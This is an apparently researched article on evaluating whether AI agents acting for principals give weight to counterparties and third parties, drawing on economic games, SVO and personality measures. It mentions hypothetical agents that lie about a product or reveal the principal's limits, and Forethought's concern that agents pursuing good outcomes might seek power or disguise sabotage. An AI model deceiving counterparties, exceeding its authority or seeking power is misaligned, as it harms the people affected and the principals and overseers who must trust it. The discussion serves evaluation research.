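# Measuring whether AI agents that act for people weigh the interests of others

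## AI agents, the people they act for and the people they affect

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf. It is usually a language model with access to tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. People have begun to use agents to dispute refunds, negotiate bills and deposits, and sell second-hand goods. Liu (2026) observes in *Faithful Delegates?* that a person who delegates such a task entrusts the agent with private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to bind them. The agent's choices also affect people who delegated nothing, and researchers have started to measure whether agents give those people's interests any weight.

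Suppose Maria wants to sell her bicycle and would accept no less than $200. Her agent posts an advertisement, and Tom, who would pay up to $300, answers it. Maria is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. Tom is the counterparty, the person on the other side of the exchange. He wants the bicycle, which has a worn front brake, for his daughter. She is a third party because she will ride it but takes no part in the negotiation. Any price between $200 and $300 leaves both Maria and Tom better off than no sale. The agent largely determines the price within that range, whether Tom hears about the brake, and who takes the bicycle across town.

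### A weight on other people's payoffs

Economists and psychologists commonly write concern for another person as a weight in a sum:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here U is the quantity that the chooser acts as if to maximise, and w, the welfare weight, is how much a dollar for the other person counts relative to a dollar for the chooser. At w = 0 the chooser is indifferent to the other person, and at w = 1 the chooser counts a dollar for either of them equally. When w is below zero, the chooser will pay to make the other person worse off. An other-regarding disposition is a stable tendency to choose as though w were above zero across many situations, not only the one observed.

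Suppose Tom has no car, and delivering the bicycle would cost Maria $10 worth of her time but save Tom a $30 taxi. If the agent counts Maria's payoff as its own and weights Tom's by w, delivery is worth −10 + 30w, which is positive when w exceeds one third. An agent with w = 0.2 declines to deliver, and an agent with w = 0.5 offers to. If Tom instead asks for $10 off the price, the discount is worth −10 + 10w, which is negative for every w below 1, so both agents refuse. Watching them only haggle over price would therefore not distinguish them from each other or from an agent that cared nothing for Tom. To detect moderate concern, a test needs choices in which the other person gains more than the chooser gives up. Psychologists use sets of such allocation choices to compute a person's Social Value Orientation, a score in degrees.

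### Whose payoff counts as "own"

What a result means in a game played for money depends on whose money is at stake. This is clear when a person plays for themselves, but it is an open question when an AI agent plays on someone's behalf.

In many experiments the researcher tells a language model that it has $100 and may share it with someone. The model cannot spend $100, so its "own" payoff is a stipulation, and the model may or may not treat it as a real stake. In the bicycle sale the money is Maria's, and she pays for any generosity toward Tom. Other tasks have no own payoff. An agent that divides appointments among strangers compares only the strangers' interests, so w describes only how it weighs one stranger's interests against another's.

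One way to keep the cases apart is to give each party its own term:

U = m × model's payoff + Maria's payoff + w × Tom's payoff + v × daughter's payoff

Maria's weight is fixed at 1, and the other weights are measured relative to it. A loyal agent has m = 0 because it should not seek anything for itself from the sale. An experiment in which the model divides "its" money compares w, the weight on the other person's interests, with m, the weight on its own, so it gives little evidence of how the same model would trade Tom's interests against Maria's. An owner who sells to Tom for $240 when he would have paid $280 is being kind at her own expense, but an agent that does the same gives Tom $40 that Maria could have had, without her agreement.

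Maria's own wishes complicate this further. If she would happily give up $10 worth of her time to save a stranger $30, then an agent that refuses delivery misrepresents her, and its disregard for the stranger is disloyal to her. So a test has to specify what the principal wants for other people as well as whose payoff comes first.

### Properties that resemble concern for others

Altruism is giving something up to benefit someone else, and a positive w describes it fairly well. Fairness concerns how the payoffs compare. Someone who dislikes unequal shares will give to a person who has less and resent giving to a person who has more, so no single w fits them. Cooperation is acting for joint benefit, which a wholly selfish party will also do if it expects a return. Spite is a negative w. Perspective-taking is working out what another person knows, wants or stands to lose, and it implies no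 particular w. An agent that infers that Tom needs the bicycle by his daughter's birthday can use that to reassure him about timing or to hold out for $300.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives spite and attachment to a concept of fairness as examples of propensities, and punitiveness as one that can support cooperation in some settings and worsen conflict in others. Perspective-taking is a capability. The distinction matters when an agent does badly, because either a missing capability or a missing propensity could be the cause. If Maria's agent never mentions the brake, it may have failed to work out that a child will be riding, or it may have worked this out and said nothing.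 Asking the same model directly who could get hurt helps show which happened. A model that names the danger when asked, but doesn't mention it while selling, has the capability and lacks the propensity, at least in that setting.

### Four games

Much of the laboratory evidence on these properties comes from four simple games. The sums below are only examples, and experimenters vary them.

In the dictator game, one player divides $10, keeping 10 − x and giving x to a second player, who has no move. Because the second player cannot respond, giving cannot be a tactic. Each dollar the first player gives up is a dollar the second receives, so under the weighted sum a player with w below 1 should give nothing and a player with w above 1 should give everything. A player who gives $5 fits neither description, and the natural explanation is a liking for equal shares.

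The ultimatum game adds a veto for the second player. The first player offers x out of $10. If the second accepts, the first gets 10 − x and the second gets x. If the second refuses, both get nothing. An offer of $5 is now weak evidence of generosity, since the first player may just fear a refusal. The second player's choice is more informative. A player who refuses an offer of $2 gives up $2 to deprive the other of $8, which makes sense under the formula only if 2 + 8w is negative, so w must be below −0.25. A single refusal does not show whether the player is acting from spite or is willing to pay to punish an unfair offer.

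In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If w is the weight a player gives the other's payoff relative to its own, then in a single round a player who expects the other to cooperate will do the same only if 3 + 3w exceeds 5, so w must be above two thirds. When the same pair play repeatedly, even a player with w = 0 may cooperate, because defecting now can lead the other to defect later. High cooperation in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence of altruism.

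The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players hold 10 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among them. Each player ends with 16 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.2 to the other three combined. For a player who gives others' tokens a weight of w relative to their own, contributing is therefore worthwhile when 0.4 + 1.2w exceeds 1, or when w is above one half.

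### Why an agent should not always give way

An agent's exploitability is how easily others can take advantage of its willingness to give or cooperate, and it shows only when the agent faces an exploiter. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a player who always defects, an agent that cooperates unconditionally earns 0 while the defector earns 50, despite the agent's perfect cooperation rate. An agent that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move loses only the opening round to the same defector, and the totals are 9 and 14. With a partner who always cooperates, both kinds of agent earn the full 30.

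The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because it thinks an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas would be unlikely to be used in most real settings. It wants to fund research on propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present.

There is a further objection to openness when an agent acts for someone else, because that person bears the loss. Liu measured this loss in simulated negotiations with a scripted counterparty. Once the agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the counterparty offers exactly those terms and does not move. A careful rule-based agent captured on average 0.70 of the gain available to its principal. When it added one sentence disclosing the limit and otherwise kept the same strategy, it captured 0.00. Liu made the counterparty harsher than present-day language models, which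 often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the zero is better read as a worst case than as a forecast. The same mechanism still applies in ordinary bargaining. If Maria's agent tells Tom that she would take $200, she will probably get $200.

### What a delegate owes, and to whom

Human agents have long had legal duties. The standard American summary of these duties is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Liu reads it as requiring an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its actual authority, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent. Lawyers group diligence with care and competence.

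Liu turned these duties into checks on the record of a negotiation. In the bicycle sale, loyalty means the agent never sells below $200. Authority means that if Maria wants to approve anything under $230, the agent asks her first. Confidentiality means it doesn't reveal her limit, or that she is moving house on Friday and has no other buyer. Candour means it makes no false factual claims on her behalf, and diligence means it pursues the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

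Nearly all of this protects Maria. Liu's headline score, "faithful success", requires the correct outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu also has a check for false claims to the counterparty, but did not use it in the published figures, so an agent could get full marks after falsely assuring Tom that the brake is new. This scope is reasonable for a benchmark of duties to a principal, and fraud law protects Tom separately, but a high loyalty score gives almost no information about w.

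The companies that build the models have their own written rules, which do mention people like Tom. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties. It gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion once they become adversarial. Under these rules, Maria's agent may not lie to Tom but may seek a good price. Being "considerate" plausibly includes telling him about the brake, though this is debatable.

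OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first value is the foundation. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected by the model's work, which includes both Tom and his daughter. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

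An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), prohibited the model from misleading third parties by default, but let users override this with an explicit instruction. It defined lying by omission only in terms of what the user would want to know, so it was unclear whether the model could stay silent about the brake. The model was to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users, and to consider third parties' preferences when interpreting an instruction. It was never to act directly for the benefit of humanity unless someone told it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change he noted affects outsiders because it lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before.

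Some think both companies ask too little. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, which predates the October revision, argues that AI systems should sometimes act unprompted for people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. In the formula, this means a small positive w. Forethought reasons that these systems will do much of society's work, so the effects of their habits will add up. It takes seriously the objections that companies could pass off their own values as public spirit, and that a system pursuing good outcomes might seek power to bring them about. It replies that the drives given to these systems should be uncontroversial, public, and subordinate to rules against deception and to human control. It concedes that sabotage by a misaligned system would be harder to recognise if the system could plausibly have meant well. It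 also reports an impression that models, especially OpenAI's, already show more public spirit than their documents would suggest. Though only an impression, this is a good reason to test behaviour rather than infer it from the rules.

### Loyalty and regard for others need separate scores

Under all of these standards, an evaluator must ask whether a delegate served its principal within the authority she gave it, and how much weight it gave to the other people its actions affected. Four imaginary agents, each selling Maria's bicycle, show why one number cannot measure both.

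| Agent | What it does | Loyalty to Maria | Regard for Tom and his daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sells at $290 after telling Tom the brake is new | High on price, though it exposes her to a claim for fraud | Low |
| B | Mentions the brake, then drops to $200 because Tom asks | Low | High |
| C | Mentions the brake, sells at $260, and offers delivery after checking with Maria | High | High |
| D | Reveals Maria's limit, sells at $200 and hides the brake | Low | Low |

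A benchmark that scores only the price ranks A first, while one that scores only what Tom receives ranks B first and rewards it for betraying Maria. Averaging the two scores does not help much, because A and B can get the same average even though they fail in opposite ways and need opposite corrections. The most informative test items are those where the agent can consider others' interests at little or no loss to the principal, as when Maria would gladly have agreed to the delivery, because a loyal agent then has no excuse for ignoring Tom. Where the interests do conflict, the right value of w is disputed, so an evaluator does better to report the weight an agent applies than to pass or fail the agent.

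## How concern for others is measured in people and what it correlates with

Psychologists and economists had studied concern for others in controlled experiments for about sixty years before anyone gave the same tests to a language model. They use tasks in which a person divides something of value with someone else, and questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Researchers who study models have borrowed both, often with little change to the wording. They compare models against the human results, which are weaker than the names of the tests suggest.

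### The SVO slider measure

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure of Social Value Orientation (SVO), the choice test that researchers most often adapt for models. A person divides points with an anonymous stranger six times, each time marking a spot on a line between two allocations. In each pair below, the person's own points come first.

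| Item | One end | Other end | Purely selfish choice | Choice with the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | any | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | any |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |

The score is an angle computed from the averages over the six items:

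SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

Someone who keeps 85 points on average and gives 70 has a ratio of (70 − 50)/(85 − 50), or 0.57, which is the tangent of an angle of about 30 degrees. Murphy and colleagues would class this person as prosocial, the category for angles between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees. People above that range are altruistic, those between −12.04 and 22.45 are individualistic, and those below −12.04 are competitive. They calculated the angle that a perfectly consistent person of each type would get, and set the boundaries halfway between the angles of neighbouring types.

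The angle is related to the welfare weight w, but different weights can produce the same angle. Under the weighted sum, the choice on each item depends on whether w exceeds a threshold. On item 6 the chooser can give up 15 points so that the other person gains 35, which is worthwhile when w exceeds 0.43. The threshold is 0.41 on item 4, 1 on item 5 and 2.33 on item 3. On item 1 the chooser gives up nothing, so any positive w is enough. All choosers with w between 0 and 0.41 therefore make the same six choices and score 7.8 degrees, and all those with w between 0.43 and 1 score 37.1 degrees. In the bicycle sale, Maria's agent would offer delivery if it weighted Tom's payoff at 0.4 but not if it weighted it at 0.2, yet it would get the same slider score in both cases.

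Almost nobody who follows the weighted sum would score 30 degrees. People with that score mostly chose points partway along a line, often near where both sides receive the same. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate a preference for equal shares from a preference for large totals. Among the 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equality and 45% closer to the largest total. The distinction matters for a delegate because an agent that prefers equal shares would split the gains from a sale evenly, even when its principal hired it to get more than half.

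Scores are fairly stable over time. When 46 students took the slider twice, a week apart, their two scores correlated at 0.92. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 members of a representative Dutch panel for six months. Correlations between scores from different months ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The average person kept 84.7 points and gave 68.8, for an average score of 28.4 degrees, but few people scored near that average because scores clustered around 8 and 35 degrees.

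People can score as prosocial without being concerned for others. Someone who marks the middle of every line keeps 80 points on average and gives 62.5, which produces an angle of 22.6 degrees, just inside the prosocial range. People who answer at random will land near there too. To screen out such responses, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues measured how far each person's pair of averages lay from the point (50, 50) and dropped anyone closer than 35. This rule excludes someone who always marks the middle, at a distance of 32.5, but keeps the person in the worked case, at 40.3. With this check and another for contradictory preferences, they excluded about 14% of responses.

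The check is at least as necessary for a language model, which may favour an option because of its position in a list. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned each line into a multiple-choice question with nine options. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) also used nine options, but read off the probability the model gave each one. A model that always picks the fifth of the nine options would score 22.9 degrees and so count as prosocial.

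The slider is also poor at detecting spite. A competitive person and a selfish person make the same choices on items 3 to 6. Item 1 lets the chooser hurt the other person without losing anything, and item 2 is the only one where doing so lowers the chooser's own payoff.

### Questionnaires about character and empathy

Personality questionnaires ask people how well a list of statements describes them. The most common framework, the Big Five, sorts personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness covers warmth, trust, modesty and a readiness to forgive. HEXACO, a rival framework with six dimensions, divides these traits between two of them. Honesty-Humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, which is roughly a reluctance to exploit people who could be exploited. HEXACO's version of Agreeableness is mainly patience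 and forgiveness, or a reluctance to retaliate. The distinction is relevant to agents because Maria's agent needs Honesty-Humility when Tom has overlooked the worn brake, and Agreeableness when he opens with an insulting offer.

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis developed in the early 1980s, is a standard empathy questionnaire. It has 28 statements in four subscales of seven:

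- Perspective-taking is the habit of considering how things look to someone else.
- Empathic concern is warmth and compassion for people in difficulty.
- Personal distress is one's own anxiety when others are in trouble.
- Fantasy is the tendency to get absorbed in the lives of fictional characters.

Of the four subscales, only empathic concern comes close to measuring a positive w. The perspective-taking statements are about how often people try to see another's side, and someone can try often and do it badly. A person high in personal distress may help or may leave. Adding the four subscales into a single empathy score therefore combines traits that can affect behavior in opposite ways. It's also hard to say what a language model's answer about feeling tense in an emergency would refer to.

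Psychologists also measure the dark traits, which involve low concern for others. The dark triad consists of Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to manipulate; narcissism, which is grandiosity and a sense of entitlement; and psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsiveness. Many psychologists now add sadism, the enjoyment of cruelty. People have an obvious reason to understate all of these traits, and a model trained to be agreeable may understate them too.

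### What the scores predict in games

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 770 studies that relate 51 traits to behavior in six economic games. The six are the four games described earlier, a commons dilemma, in which a group draws on a shared resource, and the trust game. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return.

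The table gives their pooled correlations with prosocial behavior across all games, then separately for giving in the dictator game and for accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Thielmann and colleagues corrected the figures for measurement error, so raw correlations are often slightly smaller.

| Trait | Samples | People | All games | Dictator giving | Accepting ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
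| SVO | 248 | 42,779 | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Honesty-Humility | 80 | 16,903 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 128 | 24,282 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 68 | 13,674 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Empathy | 48 | 9,252 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Machiavellianism | 43 | 6,858 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Psychopathy | 31 | 5,381 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Narcissism | 38 | 9,295 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
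| Sadism | 8 | 2,651 | −0.18 | too few | too few |

SVO had the strongest correlation of all 51 traits, but the correlation is still small. If both scores followed a bell curve, a person in the upper half on SVO would have about a 58% chance of being in the upper half on prosocial conduct, compared with 50% by chance. Thielmann and colleagues also point out that the SVO figure is probably due in part to the method, because the slider and similar measures are themselves hypothetical games about dividing points. Honesty-Humility doesn't have this advantage, yet people who describe themselves as sincere and unassuming do give away somewhat more money, which arguably makes it the more impressive predictor.

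Thielmann and colleagues predicted that a trait would correlate with behavior only in games that let people express it. Honesty-Humility predicts behavior best in dictator games, where one player can freely exploit the other. It does not predict how people respond to ultimatum offers, since they have nobody to exploit. The type of game accounted for 71% of the variation in Honesty-Humility's correlations. The prediction failed for HEXACO Agreeableness, which should have mattered most in games where players can retaliate but had about equally weak correlations in all games. Several traits with no theoretical link to concern for others, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, had correlations of almost exactly zero. An evaluator can check whether a model reproduces these near-zero correlations too.

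SVO has a longer record in games of cooperation. In *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. It was 0.39 when participants played without money at stake and 0.23 when they played for money. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24, close to that of the paid studies, when 100 people took the slider and then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, both for money. Perhaps unpaid participants act in line with the kind of person they have just said they are because doing so loses them no money. A language model is always in the unpaid condition, so 0.39 may be the fairer comparison for it, although that figure is the least informative about behavior when the stakes are real.

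*Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) found that SVO, a measure of what people want for others, also predicts how much cooperation they expect from others. A prosocial player may therefore cooperate partly because they assume the other player will. Dictator giving avoids this complication because the recipient makes no decision.

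Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator experiments found that players gave away about 28% of the sum on average. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six gave exactly half, and roughly one in twenty gave everything. Because the average combines these different types, a model that gave 28% every time would match the human mean without resembling any large group of humans. Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis and confirmed most of it, but found that dictators give less when they may also take money from the recipient. On that evidence, some of what looks like generosity is a response to the options offered. Someone who gives $2 when the choices run from $0 to $10 may be avoiding the meanest option, and giving nothing looks more respectable when taking money is also possible.

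### Consistency across games and outside the laboratory

Concern for others counts as a disposition only if it shows up in more than one situation. To test whether it does, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people play a dictator game, both roles of a trust game and a public goods game, along with several punishment games. People who were generous in one of the cooperation games tended to be generous in the others, while punishment formed a separate pattern. The researchers called this shared tendency a "cooperative phenotype". It was related to the cooperative values people professed, but not to their reports of their past behavior.

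Thielmann and colleagues report from earlier research that people's behaviour in the same game on two occasions typically correlates at about 0.7 to 0.8, and their behaviour in two different games at about 0.4. This suggests a common tendency across games, but behaviour in one game leaves most of the variation in behaviour in another unexplained.

The link is even weaker outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in field situations and their self-reported past behaviour. Choices in the games poorly explained both. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14, and only about 40% of the correlations were statistically significant.

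The weak correlation between game behaviour and real acts has two possible explanations. The games may measure only how people handle anonymous windfalls and have little to do with ordinary kindness. Or a single act, such as one donation, may be too noisy a measure of character, and game scores would correlate better with a sum over many acts. Psychologists have good evidence from other traits that adding up many behaviours improves prediction, so the second explanation is plausible. But it is of little help to someone testing an agent, who usually has only a game score and wants to predict how the agent will behave in a particular negotiation.

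### Whether people cooperate more when they decide fast

Rand, Greene and Nowak proposed in 2012 that people's first impulse is to cooperate. They argued that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, and that people notice only on reflection that an anonymous one-off game rewards selfishness. In their experiment, participants in a four-person public goods game contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait.

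Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 preregistered replications of the experiment. When they counted only participants who had obeyed the time limits, as in the original analysis, fast deciders contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original. But many people told to hurry had failed to answer in time, and excluding them undoes the random assignment, because those who can answer within seconds may differ from those who can't, for instance in how readily they understand the rules. When the researchers included everyone they had assigned, the difference nearly disappeared. They concluded that the results were consistent with a selection effect and no causal effect of time pressure.

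If a language model that works through intermediate steps is less generous than one that answers at once, research on people gives no firm basis for treating this as the same effect that deliberation is hypothesized to have on human generosity. The comparison still tempts people who study language models, because models also differ in whether they reason before answering.

### People who bargain for others

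In every study so far, people divided their own money or imagined doing so. An AI agent divides someone else's money, so its closest human counterpart is a representative, such as a union negotiator or a buyer's lawyer. Researchers have studied representatives much less, mostly in laboratory experiments in which students play assigned roles.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, let people either divide money with a recipient themselves or hire an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. People who hired an agent could replace one who gave away too much, and they never had to make the selfish choice themselves. Someone who would have given a stranger a quarter of the money can end up giving nothing through an agent, without either the person or the agent feeling fully responsible.

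Representatives also respond unevenly to what their own side wants. Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), in *Why Hawks Fly Higher than Doves*, found that when constituents disagreed, hawks, who wanted a hard line, influenced negotiators more than doves, who preferred to cooperate. Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues (2009) had earlier found hawkish minorities especially persuasive. But a hard line does not clearly serve the group's interest. Aaldering and Ten Velden (2018) found that when negotiators could make trades across several issues, representatives of dovish groups got better results both for their own side and for the two sides together.

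Negotiators who care about others may direct that concern at the people they represent, which may make them harder on outsiders. Psychologists call this pattern parochial altruism. However, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) found that people cooperated less with their own group when doing so harmed another group. The SVO slider doesn't involve acting on anyone's behalf, so the human comparison for a delegate has to come from people who act for someone else.

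### Human regularities to test in models

These findings can be turned into predictions about models:

- When helping costs nothing, a model should nearly always help. On item 1 of the slider, the Dutch panel gave the other person 79 to 82 of the 85 available points.
- Dictator giving should average near 28%, with clusters at zero and at half, and should fall when the menu includes taking.
- SVO should correlate with cooperation at roughly 0.2 to 0.4.
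- Honesty-Humility should predict giving better than Agreeableness does, with the widest gap where the recipient cannot respond.
- The dark traits should predict less giving, and extraversion and conscientiousness should predict nothing.
- Generosity in one game should go with generosity in another at about 0.4, and with conduct outside games at much less.
- Agents should give less than principals dividing their own money, and should bargain harder when some of the people they represent are hawks.

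Most of these correlations are modest in people, so a model whose behaviour in the game matched its questionnaire answers almost perfectly would depart from the human pattern. The match might arise only because the model detected that the questionnaire and the game are about the same thing. Small correlations also take many subjects to find. A researcher needs about 190 independent people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Nobody has 190 independent language models, and running one model under 190 different persona prompts does not produce an equivalent sample.

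## What models say about themselves: personality, empathy and value questionnaires

Researchers can give a language model a personality questionnaire with a short script. It sends the model the original instructions, one statement such as "Feels little sympathy for others" and the answer scale, and asks for a single number. Most researchers start a new conversation for each statement, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay consistent with them. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, treats this consistency as a property of the conversation, not evidence of a trait. A model's answers are also partly random, so careful researchers repeat the questions. Turning the randomness off gives nearly identical answers every time, but Lin warns that this setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

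Researchers score the answers using the manual written for human respondents. "Feels little sympathy for others" is a reverse-keyed statement, so agreeing with it lowers the agreeableness score. On a five-point scale, the researcher converts an answer of x to 6 − x before averaging it with the other answers.

### A prosocial profile

*Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) gave seven models a set of questionnaires twice, five days apart, and told each model to pretend to be human. The table shows three of the scales most relevant to concern for others. Each score is the average of the two sessions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The figure in brackets is the agreement between sessions, where 1 means the same answer to every statement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

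| Respondent | Honesty-Humility | Agreeableness (HEXACO) | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3.30 | 2.78 | 3.15 |
| GPT-3 | 4.91 (0.00) | 4.47 (0.56) | 2.67 (0.52) |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.91 (0.78) | 3.35 (0.96) | 3.34 (0.70) |
| GPT-4 | 3.85 (0.01) | 4.07 (0.32) | 2.17 (0.90) |
| GPT-4o | 4.54 (0.70) | 3.69 (0.85) | 2.28 (0.83) |
| Gemini | 4.16 (0.04) | 4.22 (0.25) | 2.44 (0.95) |
| Llama 3 | 4.57 (0.87) | 4.07 (0.93) | 2.45 (0.94) |
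| Mixtral | 4.47 (0.22) | 4.00 (0.76) | 3.89 (0.87) |

Every model described itself as more honest, humble and forgiving than the average person, and five of the seven as less manipulative. The stability of their answers varied widely. Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-4 on 6 and Gemini on 5.

A coefficient near zero can mean that a model's answers are unstable, or that they vary too little for the coefficient to detect consistency. GPT-3's average and spread on Honesty-Humility imply that it gave the humblest possible answer to all 16 statements in one session and to nearly all in the other, so its answers barely changed but had almost no variation to correlate. GPT-4's answers were unstable, since its two averages on the same scale differed by about 0.9 points with no update to the model in between.

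Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, found a similar profile in 44 models with a less direct method. They took 104 real queries from chatbot users and people seeking advice, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values. A reply became an item for benevolence if people who cared more about benevolence rated it as more similar to their own thoughts. The models rated the same replies under six prompts, three of which listed the answer options in reverse order.

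Most models rated replies tagged with benevolence, security and self-direction above their own average rating, and those tagged with power, achievement and tradition below it. The models were roughly neutral on universalism. In Shalom Schwartz's underlying theory, benevolence is concern for people one is close to, while universalism covers regard for strangers. Universalism is therefore more relevant than benevolence to Maria's agent, which has to deal with a stranger answering an advertisement.

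### Agreement with opposite statements

A person who agrees that they are extraverted will usually deny being introverted. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, checked whether models do the same, using a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. For each respondent, they reversed the scores on statements where agreement indicates less of a trait, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on the other statements. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

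Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, took this much further, with 56 models, 20,993 people and a 300-item questionnaire. They split each respondent's answers on a trait into two parts. If F is the average raw answer to the forward-keyed statements, R is the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, and 3 is the middle of the scale, then:

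trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Someone who averages 4 on statements about worrying and 2 on statements about keeping calm has a neuroticism score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a neuroticism score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. Five models gave every statement the same rating.

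Meyer and colleagues found that models can be biased towards either agreement or disagreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a bias towards answering "no" in English, German and Polish, whether or not "no" meant disagreement.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they cast the most doubt on rankings of one model over another. They cast less doubt on the finding that models in general score above people, provided the scale has equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed statements, because the bias then cancels out in the average. Many scales are not balanced this way. In the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the standard empathy questionnaire, only two of the seven perspective-taking statements are reverse-keyed, so a model that answered 5 to all seven would score 3.9 out of 5 without distinguishing between them. More capable models are somewhat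 less biased. The ten proprietary models in the study were less biased than the 46 open ones, and on agreeableness their bias was typically about the same as a person's.

### How a scale can be reliable and invalid

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its items move together across respondents. In its simplest form:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

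Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Psychologists usually want a value above 0.7.

Suppose the models in a group have no traits and differ only in how readily they agree with statements. Half of the variation in each answer comes from this readiness and half is noise, so any two items correlate at 0.5. Ten forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the score, then give an alpha of 0.91, which would normally indicate high reliability. If the researcher rewords five of the items to mean the opposite and flips their scores, the average correlation drops to about −0.06 and alpha becomes negative. The high alpha came entirely from wording all the items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks, where an instrument's apparent reliability among models depended almost entirely on its balance of forward-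 and reverse-keyed items.

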